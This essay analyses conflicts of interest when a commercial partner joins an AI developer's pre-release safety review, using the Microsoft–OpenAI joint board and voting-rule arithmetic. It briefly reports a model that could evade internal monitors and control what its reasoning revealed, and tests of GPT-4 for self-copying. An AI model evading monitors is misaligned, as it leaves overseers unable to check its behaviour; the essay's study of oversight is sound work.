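# Conflicts of interest when a commercial partner sits on an AI developer's deployment safety review

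## What a pre-release safety review is and what makes a reviewer independent

Before releasing a new model, an AI developer usually conducts a deployment safety review to decide whether the model may go to users, in which product, and with what safeguards. A developer can run this review alone, but some have given a role in it to a commercial partner, meaning a company that invests in the developer, supplies its computing, sells its models, or does several of these. Such a partner has a say in whether a model is safe to release and earns money when it is released. The best-documented case is Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*, Microsoft told the UK government in October 2023 that the two companies had together set capability thresholds, and that any model reaching one went to a joint Deployment Safety Board before it was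 first released or used in another product.

### What the review examines and decides

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives a fair picture of how a large company reviews a model before release. Staff first run the model on general benchmarks, such as reasoning and software engineering, to see whether it is capable enough to need closer testing. If it is, they test for dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They try to find the most the model can do by training it further on the task or giving it tools, since an attacker might do the same. This stage also includes red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The model then gets a rating of low, medium, high or critical for each danger. If a rating is high or critical, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, and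 tests it again.

Executives make the final decision based on a recommendation, which must include an argument that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The wording does not limit those benefits to benefits for the public.

OpenAI divides the work a little differently. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of directors oversees the decision. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it explained that the group reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, bars release while the remaining risk exceeds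 an acceptable level. The company "may" ask outside experts for their opinion, at its discretion.

A safety review can end in a delayed or limited release, as well as in approval or rejection. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. In one set of tests, Astra then refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions first.

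OpenAI released Astra two days after that announcement, despite knowing about its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control than Sol over what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to try. But OpenAI noted that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Another reviewer could have asked for another month before release based on the same results.

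Test scores can't determine how much leftover risk is too much. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, call this decision arguably the hardest step in the safety engineering of general-purpose models, because it requires both technical and moral judgment. They argue, with the EU's AI Act in mind, that neither the safety team nor its managers should make the moral part of the decision alone. This is also the step that a reviewer's own interests can influence most.

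The company that trains a model and the company that puts it into a product can be different. Gipiškis and colleagues call them the upstream and downstream providers, and they distinguish the model from the system around it. ChatGPT, for example, combined a model (at first GPT-3.5) with a separate content filter. A model that looks safe behind one filter may reach users through another product with a weaker one, so approving the model doesn't establish that every product built on it is safe. Microsoft leaves some of the testing to those who build on a model, because certain risks depend on the setting in which it is used. Its own framework also covers other companies' models, but only if Microsoft modifies them using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Lighter changes fall under its general AI governance programme.

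A partner in a joint review may therefore be judging the developer's model while also making a product that depends on it.

### Conflict of interest, capture and independence

A reviewer has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose from the verdict, whether or not the verdict is biased. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, divides a conflict into a primary interest, such as the welfare of patients, a secondary interest, such as income, and circumstances in which the second might unduly influence the first. It treats most secondary interests as legitimate within limits, and focuses on money mainly because money is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship. In a deployment safety review, the primary interest is the safety of the people whom the model may affect, and the partner's secondary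 interest is what it earns from a release. According to *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, organisations can have conflicts of interest just as individuals can, and avoiding a loss counts as a benefit.

The National Academies committee holds that a conflict of interest charge concerns a person's situation, not their character, so the frequent reply that money would never sway them doesn't answer it. Outsiders can rarely establish a reviewer's motives, and a serious attempt to do so would be intrusive. Judging reviewers by their decisions is also difficult, because most of the people affected can't assess those decisions, and the experts who can may discover a bad one only after it has done harm. The committee adds that people can be influenced without noticing it.

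Some hard release decisions involve no conflict of interest. OpenAI expected its restrictions on Astra to slow down people who defend computer systems as well as those who attack them. Weighing those two effects is closer to what the committee calls a conflict of obligation, in which two legitimate duties conflict. It becomes a conflict of interest if one of the reviewers sells security software that runs on the model.

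Capture is a more serious charge, that a review body has come to serve those it reviews instead of those it should protect. The term comes from the study of government regulators. In their introduction to a volume on the subject, Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's intent and action. To show capture, they require a defensible account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused much of the shift. The fact that an industry benefits from a rule is little evidence of capture. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced, from weak capture, where outside influence reduces the regulation's benefit but the public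 still gains from it.

The idea of regulatory capture applies only partly to AI companies. A regulator starts outside the industry, and the industry has to win it over. A commercial partner with a seat on a review is an insider from the start, so it has a conflict of interest before there is any sign of capture.

Accountants have the most useful vocabulary for independence. IESBA (2024), the international board that writes the profession's ethics code, distinguishes two kinds. Independence in fact, which the code calls independence of mind, means reaching a conclusion free of influences that compromise one's judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding ties so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably doubt the reviewer's objectivity. The outsider need not be an accountant but has to weigh the relevant facts, so vague suspicion isn't enough. A partner's engineer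 might vote honestly and still lack independence in appearance. The National Academies committee is wary of the related phrase "appearance of a conflict" because it suggests that no real conflict exists until somebody gives in to it.

IESBA sorts the threats to independence into five kinds. Translated to a joint review, they might look like this:

- Self-interest: the reviewer's employer takes a share of the revenue from the model under review.
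- Self-review: the reviewer's own team built the content filter that the review has to judge.
- Familiarity: after years of working beside the developer's staff, the reviewer takes their test results on trust.
- Intimidation, or pressure: an executive reminds the reviewer that the launch date is already public.
- Advocacy: the reviewer's company has been telling customers how safe the model is.

An accountant who finds such a threat can remove its cause, reduce it with a safeguard, or turn the work down. A common safeguard is a check by a second, impartial person. For some ties, no safeguard is enough. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), gives an example close to the present case: auditors may not hold a financial interest in a company they audit. The code binds accountants but does not cover a cloud provider's staff who take part in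 a chatbot's safety review.

### The ties a partner may have

Commercial partners tend to have several ties to a developer at once. Under the revised partnership terms that OpenAI announced, Microsoft has intellectual-property rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. When OpenAI announced new funding and partners in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) stated that the news did not change the terms between them. The main kinds of tie create competing incentives, some stronger than others.

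| Tie | Pull towards release | Pull towards caution |
|---|---|---|
| Equity (shares in the developer) | Successful launches raise the value of the stake | A disaster could wipe the stake out |
| Revenue share | Nothing comes in until the model sells, so every week of delay costs money | Slight, unless a scandal would hurt later sales |
| Cloud contract | A popular model uses more of the partner's computing | Slight, though a delay costs less here, because training and testing also use computing |
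| Licence to use the model in the partner's products | New features to sell | The partner's name is on the product, and complaints and lawsuits may come to it first |
| Early access to models | A head start that loses its value if the release slips | More time to find faults before the public does |

The effect of equity is the hardest of these to predict. A long-term shareholder has good reason to fear a catastrophe, but it can lose no more than the value of its shares, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit. This makes the shareholder more inclined to favour release. A partner that licenses the developer's model for its own product may also compete with the developer's product, and so might want that product delayed. João Sedoc of New York University told CNBC, in an article carried by NBC New York, that Microsoft and OpenAI had "synergies and competition at the same time". A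 conflict of interest can therefore make a reviewer too strict as well as too lenient, or strict about the other company's launch and lenient about its own.

Commercial pressure reaches the review whether or not a partner attends, because the developer isn't neutral either. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had earlier said that it would release nothing above medium risk. By August 2026 it was preparing another version of those rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

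### Two views of the partner's seat

On one view, a party with money at stake cannot judge safety impartially, even in good faith, and should have no vote. Release decisions are often close calls, and a small unnoticed preference is enough to tip them. Auditors are not allowed to own shares in their clients, however honest they are, and a misjudged model could do more harm than misjudged accounts. The public may also not believe a correct verdict if it comes from people who profit by it.

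The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* argued that if OpenAI has to share its models with Microsoft, and Microsoft is less careful, OpenAI's own caution hardly matters. The writer later doubted that Microsoft had full real-time access to the models, and complained that neither company had made the terms clear.

Those who would keep the partner compare the review with what would remain if the partner left, which would often be the developer judging its own model. The partner knows things the developer may not, such as who its customers are, what other software the model will connect to, and how people misuse products of that kind. It also has its own lawyers and its own reputation to protect. Because it is a separate organisation, its managers can notice mistakes that the developer has persuaded itself to overlook. Carpenter and Moss apply a similar test to regulators when they ask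 whether the public is still better off than with no regulation at all, and a biased second reviewer could pass that test.

Commercial partners and outside experts both have weaknesses as reviewers. Fear of lawsuits gives a partner reason to guard against harms that can be traced back to it, but these may not include harm by a hacker who quietly used the model. If the partner and the developer both profit from a release, they may also make the same mistake, in which case the second review adds little. An outside expert with no stake in the release may lack access to the model, knowledge of the product, or the power to stop the release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) examines consumer products and the energy industry and concludes that good policy builds on industry expertise while also providing for independent verification of safety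 claims. This supports hearing from the partner but doesn't settle who should have the vote.

The conclusion for a given review probably depends on how much the partner would lose from an unsafe release compared with what it would earn from a quick one, and on whether its vote can only add a second refusal or can also replace the developer's vote.

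## When a second company's vote makes a review stricter or weaker

Whether a commercial partner makes a review stricter depends first on how its vote combines with the developer's. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied this problem for organisations in general in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. People who judge projects sometimes accept bad ones and reject good ones, and the way an organisation combines their decisions affects how often it makes each error. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every judge approves it, while in a polyarchy one judge's approval is enough, so a project may go ahead even if another judge has rejected it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones. A safety review run by two companies is a hierarchy if both must approve a release and a polyarchy if either can approve it alone.

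### The same partner under different rules

As a hypothetical example, suppose the developer's reviewers wrongly approve 20% of unsafe models. The partner's reviewers wrongly approve 40%, because they know the models less well or are more eager to see them on sale.

Suppose the developer misses the problem in 20% of unsafe models, the partner misses it in 40%, and their errors are independent. If both must approve a release, an unsafe model gets out only when both miss the problem, which happens 8% of the time (40% of 20%). The partner's vote therefore prevents more than half of the unsafe releases the developer would have allowed on its own, even though the partner misses twice as many problems. If either company can release the model alone, an unsafe model is stopped only when both catch the problem, which happens 48% of the time (80% of 60%). The other 52% of unsafe models get out, more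 than if only one company, even the partner, made the decision.

Letting either company release a model on its own works so badly because the more optimistic reviewer always decides. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, describes the same effect in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, a company that releases a model over its partner's objections is more likely than the partner to have underestimated the danger.

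The stricter rule also holds back more safe models. If each company wrongly refuses 10% of safe models, and 10 in every 100 models are unsafe, adding the partner's veto stops 1.2 more unsafe models per 100 but holds up about 8 more safe ones. The veto is worth having if an unsafe release does more than about seven times as much harm as a needless delay. The harm from releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would easily exceed that threshold, while the harm from releasing one whose worst fault is rudeness is less likely to.

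A larger panel might decide by majority. If three independent reviewers each wrongly approve 20% of unsafe models, the panel approves 10.4% of them. Replacing one reviewer with the partner's, who wrongly approves 40%, raises this to 16.8%, because the partner's vote can help outvote a correct refusal. When both companies must approve, a lenient partner can't cause the release of a model the developer would have stopped, provided the developer keeps reviewing as carefully as before.

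A later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), examines how much consensus a committee should require, given the harm from wrong approvals and wrong rejections and the cost of more evaluation. No single level is best for every committee. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) extends this work and shows that the best voting rule never becomes more lenient as wrong approvals become more harmful.

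### When both reviewers make the same mistakes

The 8% figure is correct only if the two companies' mistakes are unrelated. If the partner misses every unsafe model that the developer misses, 20% of unsafe models get through, as they would without the partner.

| Who decides | Unsafe models released if errors are independent | If errors overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 20% | 20% |
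| Developer and partner, both must approve | 8% | 20% |
| Developer and partner, either can release | 52% | 40% |
| Majority of three developer's reviewers | 10.4% | 20% |
| Majority of two developer's reviewers and one partner's | 16.8% | 20% |

Real reviewers would fall somewhere between the two columns. They may use the same tests, come from the same small profession and work towards the same launch date. Arbuzov distinguishes chance errors, which tend to cancel out when several people judge, from shared bias, which doesn't. If the correlation between their biases is 0.9, twelve judges remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Their average still looks more precise, so the panel becomes more confident while remaining almost as biased as one member. A standing panel member also brings the same bias to every case, which may tilt successive close decisions in the same direction.

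Li and Hai measured overlap of this kind among AI judges. They had 28 language models approve or reject items with known answers in four tasks, including code review and fact-checking, and collected 174,384 votes. They assumed that each vote reflected an underlying score, and estimated how strongly the models' scores were correlated on good items and on bad items. The average correlation between openly available models from different families was about 0.6. Running the same model again produced almost the same votes, so a majority of three runs was hardly better than a single run.

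At a correlation of 0.6, the two companies in the illustration would together release about 15% of unsafe models under the both-must-approve rule. That is closer to the 20% they would release if their errors overlapped completely than to the 8% if their errors were independent. Company reviewers' errors may overlap more or less than those of language models answering benchmark questions. The result applies most directly where both companies use similar AI models to grade their safety tests.

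Overlap also depends on whether the second reviewer starts from the evidence or from the first reviewer's conclusion. Hospitals often have two nurses check a dose of medicine. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on the practice, cites observations in which nurses did more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of them were fully independent. In most, something the first nurse said or did influenced the second, and those checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. A partner that reads the developer's safety report and finds it convincing is in much the same position as the second nurse.

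### When each side relies on the other

A second reviewer can also affect how careful the first one is. In the illustration, suppose the developer's staff come to rely on the partner to catch problems, take less care, and wrongly approve 50% of unsafe models instead of 20%. If the two companies' errors are independent, the both-must-approve rule lets 20% through (40% of 50%), the same share as when the developer reviewed alone. If their errors overlap completely, 40% get through, which is twice as many. With complete overlap, any loss of care by the developer makes the joint review worse than the developer's original review.

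The political scientist Scott Sagan raised this problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after experts told Congress that American nuclear sites needed more guards against terrorism. Engineers often add spare parts so that one can fail safely, but Sagan argued that extra guards could make a site less secure, for three reasons:

- Common-mode error: an added component can introduce a fault that brings down the whole system. Each new guard is another person who might be working for the attackers.
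- Social shirking: people do less when they believe that others will do the job.
- Overcompensation: people who feel safer take more risks.

Adding a partner to a safety review could cause three problems. If the partner needs its own copy of the model for testing, somebody could steal the model from the partner as well as from the developer. The developer's testers may become less careful. Managers who know that a second company will check the model may also attempt a riskier release than they would alone.

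The cognitive scientist Donald Norman applied Sagan's argument to reviewers in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspected that the number of reviewers contributed to the failure, but did not test this. He also warned that the most dedicated workers will bypass a safety rule that stops them from finishing their work. A slow joint review could therefore encourage the bypasses it is meant to prevent.

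Researchers disagree about how strong these effects are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that no public data existed on their strength and that Sagan's result depended on the numbers he had assumed. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards achieve nothing. When Bunn instead had each newcomer reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the guards' combined effectiveness rose far higher and never collapsed. Even on Sagan's numbers, two guards at 60% each, acting independently, stop 84% of attacks, compared with 75% for one guard, and the decline begins only with the third. This is mildly encouraging for a review by two companies. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a guard force and found that common-mode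 errors could make extra guards counterproductive and that shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not make extra guards counterproductive.

Experiments suggest that people check less thoroughly when they can see the results of an earlier check. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked volunteers to search images for rare targets, a task modelled on reading mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one person searching after the other. When the second person couldn't see the first person's marks, neither put in less effort. When the marks were visible, the second person spent significantly less time searching. Pairs still found more targets than people working alone in both experiments, so the second check helped, but less than it would have without the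 loss of effort. Cymek also cites an earlier study in which two people monitored an automated chemical plant at the same time. Together, they did not check a significantly larger share of the plant's decisions than one person working alone.

These volunteers had no financial stake in the result. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, asks when a politician should give several agencies the same task. Duplication can help if the agencies' aims differ from the politician's. It helps less if even one agency's aims are close to the politician's, and several agencies may then do worse than one because each leaves the effort to the others. By this reasoning, a second reviewer benefits the public more when the developer is in a hurry, and a careful developer might do better working alone.

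Even a diligent reviewer can be too deferential. When both sides must approve, a refusal changes the outcome only if the other side has approved, and that approval is some evidence that the model is safe. A reviewer with doubts may reason that the other side probably knows better, and vote yes. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that when jurors reason this way, requiring a unanimous verdict can lead to more wrongful convictions as well as more wrongful acquittals. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Many voted to convict against their own information, as the theory predicted. But groups that needed unanimity still convicted wrongly less often than groups that decided by majority, which favours the stricter rule.

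### Collusion

Besides being careless or too trusting, the two companies might help each other at the public's expense. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that preceded his 1986 article, analyses an organisation with three levels: a principal who wants a job done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who reports on the agent. In his example, a worker makes parts and an engineer checks a sample for faults. The owner can't see the faults and has to rely on the engineer's report.

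If the engineer earns a fixed salary and the owner can see every payment, the engineer has no reason to lie. But if the worker and the engineer can exchange favours in secret, and the owner pays less for faulty parts, the two of them gain by hiding the faults and sharing the extra pay. In the extreme case, the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner would do better without an engineer. If some sign of the parts' true quality appears later, the owner can avoid this by making the engineer's pay depend on it.

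In a joint review, the public is roughly in the owner's position, with the partner as the engineer and the developer as the worker. But unlike Tirole's engineer, a partner that takes a share of the revenue doesn't need a secret favour to be lenient, because its contract openly lets it earn more when it approves a model. Its liability for traceable harm gives it a reason to be stricter, much as pay that depended on the true quality would.

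Tirole is mostly concerned with favours other than money, because money leaves evidence. Defence contractors, for instance, give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with. Two AI companies could trade early access to a model or better licence terms. If the same board reviews products from both, each could go easy on the other's launches. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, also consider an agent who pays the supervisor not to look at all. The equivalent here would be an agreement to skip a test, so that there is no bad result to hide.

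Long relationships make such bargains easier to keep, since each side can later punish the other for breaking them. Tirole therefore suggests rotating supervisors and using independent auditors, though he notes that the auditors need watching too. Rotating a commercial partner's staff would be of limited use, because even reviewers with no old friendships at the developer would work for a company with the same financial interest in the verdict.

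Outsiders who see only the votes will struggle to tell collusion from honest agreement. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, models a court that someone may control, and a controlled court always convicts unanimously. If control is likely enough, a conviction with one dissenter is stronger evidence of guilt than a unanimous one, because the dissent shows that the court wasn't controlled. This reversal requires at least three judges. With two reviewers, the risk of collusion only makes two approvals less convincing.

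### Delay by a partner with a rival product

A partner with a rival product can lose more from a launch than it earns from its share of the revenue. Suppose a new model would earn the developer $10 million a week and the partner would receive 20% of that, or $2 million. If the launch would also cost the partner's own product $3 million a week, the partner is $1 million better off for every week of delay.

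Under the both-must-approve rule, the partner can delay a release without refusing approval, by asking for another round of tests or taking a long time to read the results. The developer would struggle to prove that a request for more tests is unreasonable, because test scores don't determine how much risk is too much. If the partner's strategy leads it to hold up half of all safe models instead of 10%, the veto in the earlier example delays about 40 additional safe models per 100, compared with 8 under an honest veto. An unsafe release would then have to be about 34 times as harmful as a delay for the veto to be worth keeping.

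The partner could also offer to drop its objections in return for better commercial terms. Tirole mentions a similar abuse within firms, where a supervisor can blackmail a worker by threatening dismissal. He sees this as one reason for firms to limit supervisors' discretion with fixed rules. For a joint review, such rules might require written reasons for any delay and the same tests for both companies' products. If the partner demanded three months of testing for the developer's chatbot but only three weeks for its own, it would find the difference hard to explain on safety grounds.

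A deadline for the partner's answer would also help, but its effect depends on what happens when it expires. If silence counts as consent, a busy or indifferent partner approves whatever it doesn't read, but if silence counts as refusal, a partner can still deliberately stall by not answering. Sending the dispute to someone with no stake in either company's product would avoid both problems, if the companies could agree on that person.

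### Votes, evidence and control of the model

Anyone judging a joint review therefore needs to know who votes, and for which company. Even on a board with three members from each company, a simple majority lets one company release a model with a single vote from the other side. If one of its members is chair and has a casting vote, it may not need any. It also matters whether the voters are safety staff or executives responsible for sales, and whether their managers can overrule them.

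The decision rule has to specify which deployments need joint review, as well as how the final vote works. A joint review might cover a model's first release but exempt a later version or a small trial in one country. Each exemption leaves one company to decide alone, so the approval rate for major launches may be a poor measure of how much the second company checks.

The evidence behind the votes is just as important. A partner that runs its own tests on the model may find something new, especially if it records its conclusions before seeing the developer's. If it only receives a summary, it can still object to the developer's reasoning but is unlikely to discover a danger the developer didn't test for.

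Finally, the effect of an approval rule depends on who physically controls the model. A developer may train and run its models on the partner's servers, and the partner may have its own copy to build into products. Each company can then release the model without the other's help, so a written rule requiring both to approve works only as long as both choose to obey it. Microsoft, for example, reportedly tested GPT-4 in India before the joint board had approved it. If both companies in the illustration released whatever their own reviewers approved, the share of unsafe models reaching the public would rise from 8% to 52% without any change to the written rule. Bunn describes a stricter arrangement for nuclear weapons, where at least two people must be present whenever anyone handles them. The equivalent for an AI model would be a technical lock that neither company could open alone.

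## The joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI: money, powers and procedure

Microsoft and OpenAI started their joint safety board in 2021, two years into a partnership in which Microsoft supplied money and computing power and gained rights over what OpenAI built. The terms of that partnership determined what Microsoft stood to gain from each release it helped review.

### What Microsoft paid and what it received

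In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Their memo became an exhibit in the 2026 trial of a lawsuit against both companies by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. GeekWire reported from the trial that Scott had warned that Google was pulling ahead and that building a comparable programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky. He also wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what to build for Azure, its cloud service. Within six months of the deal the two companies had a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train what became GPT-3.

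According to notes by Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team and later co-founded Anthropic, the deal also let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI, which affected one of OpenAI's safety commitments. OpenAI's charter promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Amodei put this promise at the top of a list of safety demands for the negotiations, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to keep it. Amodei found the new merger provision as the deal was closing. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud, and a colleague had to confirm it. Altman does not remember this.

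A veto over mergers gave Microsoft a say in whether OpenAI could join a rival, though it would not have stopped OpenAI from helping one in other ways. Later testimony fits Amodei's account. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on deals, agreed under cross-examination that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit company and had effective approval rights over its major transactions. Wetter said Microsoft had never rejected a request, GeekWire reported. That is weak evidence that the veto had no effect, because OpenAI's managers may not have proposed deals they expected Microsoft to block.

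Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020 and invested again in 2021. By April 2022 it was preparing to invest $10 billion more. In an email that GeekWire reported from the trial, Satya Nadella, its chief executive, worried that OpenAI might outgrow Microsoft as Microsoft had outgrown IBM, its early partner in personal computers. Microsoft announced the investment in January 2023, bringing its total to about $13 billion.

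That same month, Microsoft president Brad Smith sent the company's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return, about seven times the investment. A footnote showed a 20% annual increase starting in 2025, which would roughly double the return within four years. At the trial, Nadella confirmed the figures but said the return could just as easily have been zero, according to GeekWire.

OpenAI capped its investors' profits at the time. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) presented the cap as part of a structure that let the company put safety first. But if Smith's projection was realistic, the cap still allowed a sevenfold return, so it did little to reduce Microsoft's financial interest in successful releases.

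### What Microsoft gained from early release

Microsoft depended on OpenAI's schedule. Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing power away from its own AI teams. If OpenAI delayed a model, the Microsoft products built on it would be late too. Microsoft therefore had more reason to hurry OpenAI's launches than to stall them, as a partner with a strong model of its own might want to do.

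In 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where programmers share code, released Copilot, an assistant that uses OpenAI's technology to complete programs. Executives in other parts of Microsoft objected that Copilot's mistakes would damage the company's reputation. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, later said that he overrode them. Copilot cost $10 a month, and within a year its annual revenue had passed $100 million. Concern for reputation is one of the main reasons to expect a commercial partner to be careful, but in this case the executive whose division had the product to sell overruled the people who raised it.

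Downloads of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, rose eightfold after Microsoft added GPT-4 in early 2023, but Google kept about nine in ten searches. Wetter testified that the whole partnership had brought in about $9.5 billion in direct revenue by March 2025. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's total spending on OpenAI, including data centres, was due to exceed $100 billion by June 2026. When the joint board reviewed GPT-4, large early returns were therefore still mostly a hope.

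Both companies also had a safety argument for releasing models early. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI released its models to gradually larger groups because tests can't anticipate every misuse and developers need to learn from real use. Scott favoured the same approach for Microsoft's products. The argument has some merit, since users do find faults that testers miss, but it gave both reviewers the same principled reason to favour early release, which was also profitable.

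### How a model goes through review

Before its AI Safety Summit in 2023, the UK government asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. Microsoft and OpenAI gave their main account of the joint board in their answers that October. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes the procedure most fully. OpenAI's answer is shorter but clearer about what the board decides.

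The process starts when a model due for first release, or for use in a further product, reaches one of the companies' joint capability thresholds. Neither company told the UK government what the thresholds are, so outsiders can't check whether a particular model should have gone to the joint board.

Staff at the two companies then prepare documents, which Microsoft calls artefacts, recording how they identified, measured and tried to reduce the model's risks. They draw on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for AI products, and on OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. The evidence can include adversarial testing (red-teaming) and third-party evaluations, but only "as appropriate", so the companies can decide that no outsider needs to test a model. The review also covers "capability discovery", which presumably means looking for abilities the developers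 did not know the model had.

If the two companies' staff prepare this evidence together, however, neither side is likely to form its own view first.

According to OpenAI (2023), the joint board then approved decisions "by either party" to deploy a model above the threshold. The review therefore applied to Microsoft's launches as well as OpenAI's, and OpenAI's reviewers could at least argue against a Microsoft product they thought unsafe. The joint board had no say in whether to train a model. By the time it reviewed a model, the companies had already paid for the training and could recover the cost only by releasing something.

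After the joint board reviews a model, Microsoft alone reviews the product that contains it, where it can add safeguards and measure their effect. For Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, Microsoft added content filters and links to sources. It also limited the number of exchanges in each session, because long conversations tended to drift, and released the product to a small group first. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), senior experts examine each product team's tests and can require changes before launch.

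This extra review may have made Microsoft's products safer, but it did nothing for people who used the same model through ChatGPT. It also had its own conflict of interest. In 2023, Microsoft's senior body for difficult AI decisions was its Responsible AI Council, chaired by Smith, who sent Microsoft's board the $92 billion projection, and Scott, who had asked for the first $1 billion. A reasonable outsider could doubt the council's independence, though this doesn't show that either man put money before safety. Neither company told the UK government whether Smith or Scott had any part in the joint board.

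### The review of GPT-4

OpenAI called GPT-4 the first deployment eligible for review by the joint board, while Microsoft reported that the process had covered several frontier models, including GPT-4. Both statements could be true if the other models came between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and October of that year. If OpenAI was right, the board had no eligible case for well over a year after the companies set it up, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, must have fallen below the threshold for review.

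OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before its public release, Altman told the Senate. It also brought in outside experts, and OpenAI gave the UK government some of their results:

- On nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, GPT-4 sometimes saved testers several hours of research compared with a search engine. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to help someone acquire such a weapon.
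- On hacking, it could explain some security flaws in short programs but was poor at writing code to exploit them. OpenAI then trained it to refuse malicious requests of this kind.
- On autonomy, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without help. They were ineffective at this.

These results probably reached the joint board, but neither company confirmed this. The companies also did not report what else the board saw, whether it asked for changes, or whether anyone voted against release. OpenAI wrote that it had learned "valuable lessons" from the review and would use them in its Preparedness Framework, but did not list them. People later disputed whether particular versions of GPT-4 had been through the review.

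More is known about Microsoft's own tests. One tester asked GPT-4 to play an adult grooming a child, and it did so convincingly enough that Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI engineering at Microsoft, ordered new safeguards. This is good evidence that a partner's testers can find serious problems, but it doesn't show how the joint board would have acted if fixing one had meant missing a launch date.

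### The rules that the companies did not disclose

The companies' submissions to the UK government left out most of what an outsider would need to judge whether the joint board was independent.

| Question | What the companies disclosed in October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Which deployments need approval? | Those by either company above a capability threshold, but not where the threshold lies |
| Who sits on the joint board, and what are their jobs? | Not disclosed |
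| How many votes does each company have, and how many does a release need? | Not disclosed |
| Who breaks a tie? | Not disclosed |
| Can a company appeal, and to whom? | Not disclosed |
| Does the joint board publish its decisions or reasons? | Not disclosed |

The most important omission is the voting rule, which neither company stated. Since the joint board "approves" deployments, the natural guess is that both companies had to approve each one. If one company could outvote the other or settle a tie, the board would have been a much weaker check than its name suggests.

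The companies also did not describe any technical barrier to releasing a model without the board's approval. Microsoft was the only company to which OpenAI gave the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its most powerful models. According to Microsoft, their agreement also let each company sell OpenAI's technology independently. Either company could therefore easily have bypassed the board.

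In written testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, Altman described how OpenAI had tested the model and told senators that Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board of directors and did not control the company. He did not mention the joint safety board, although it gave Microsoft a more direct role in release decisions than most investors have.

### The companies' case for the design

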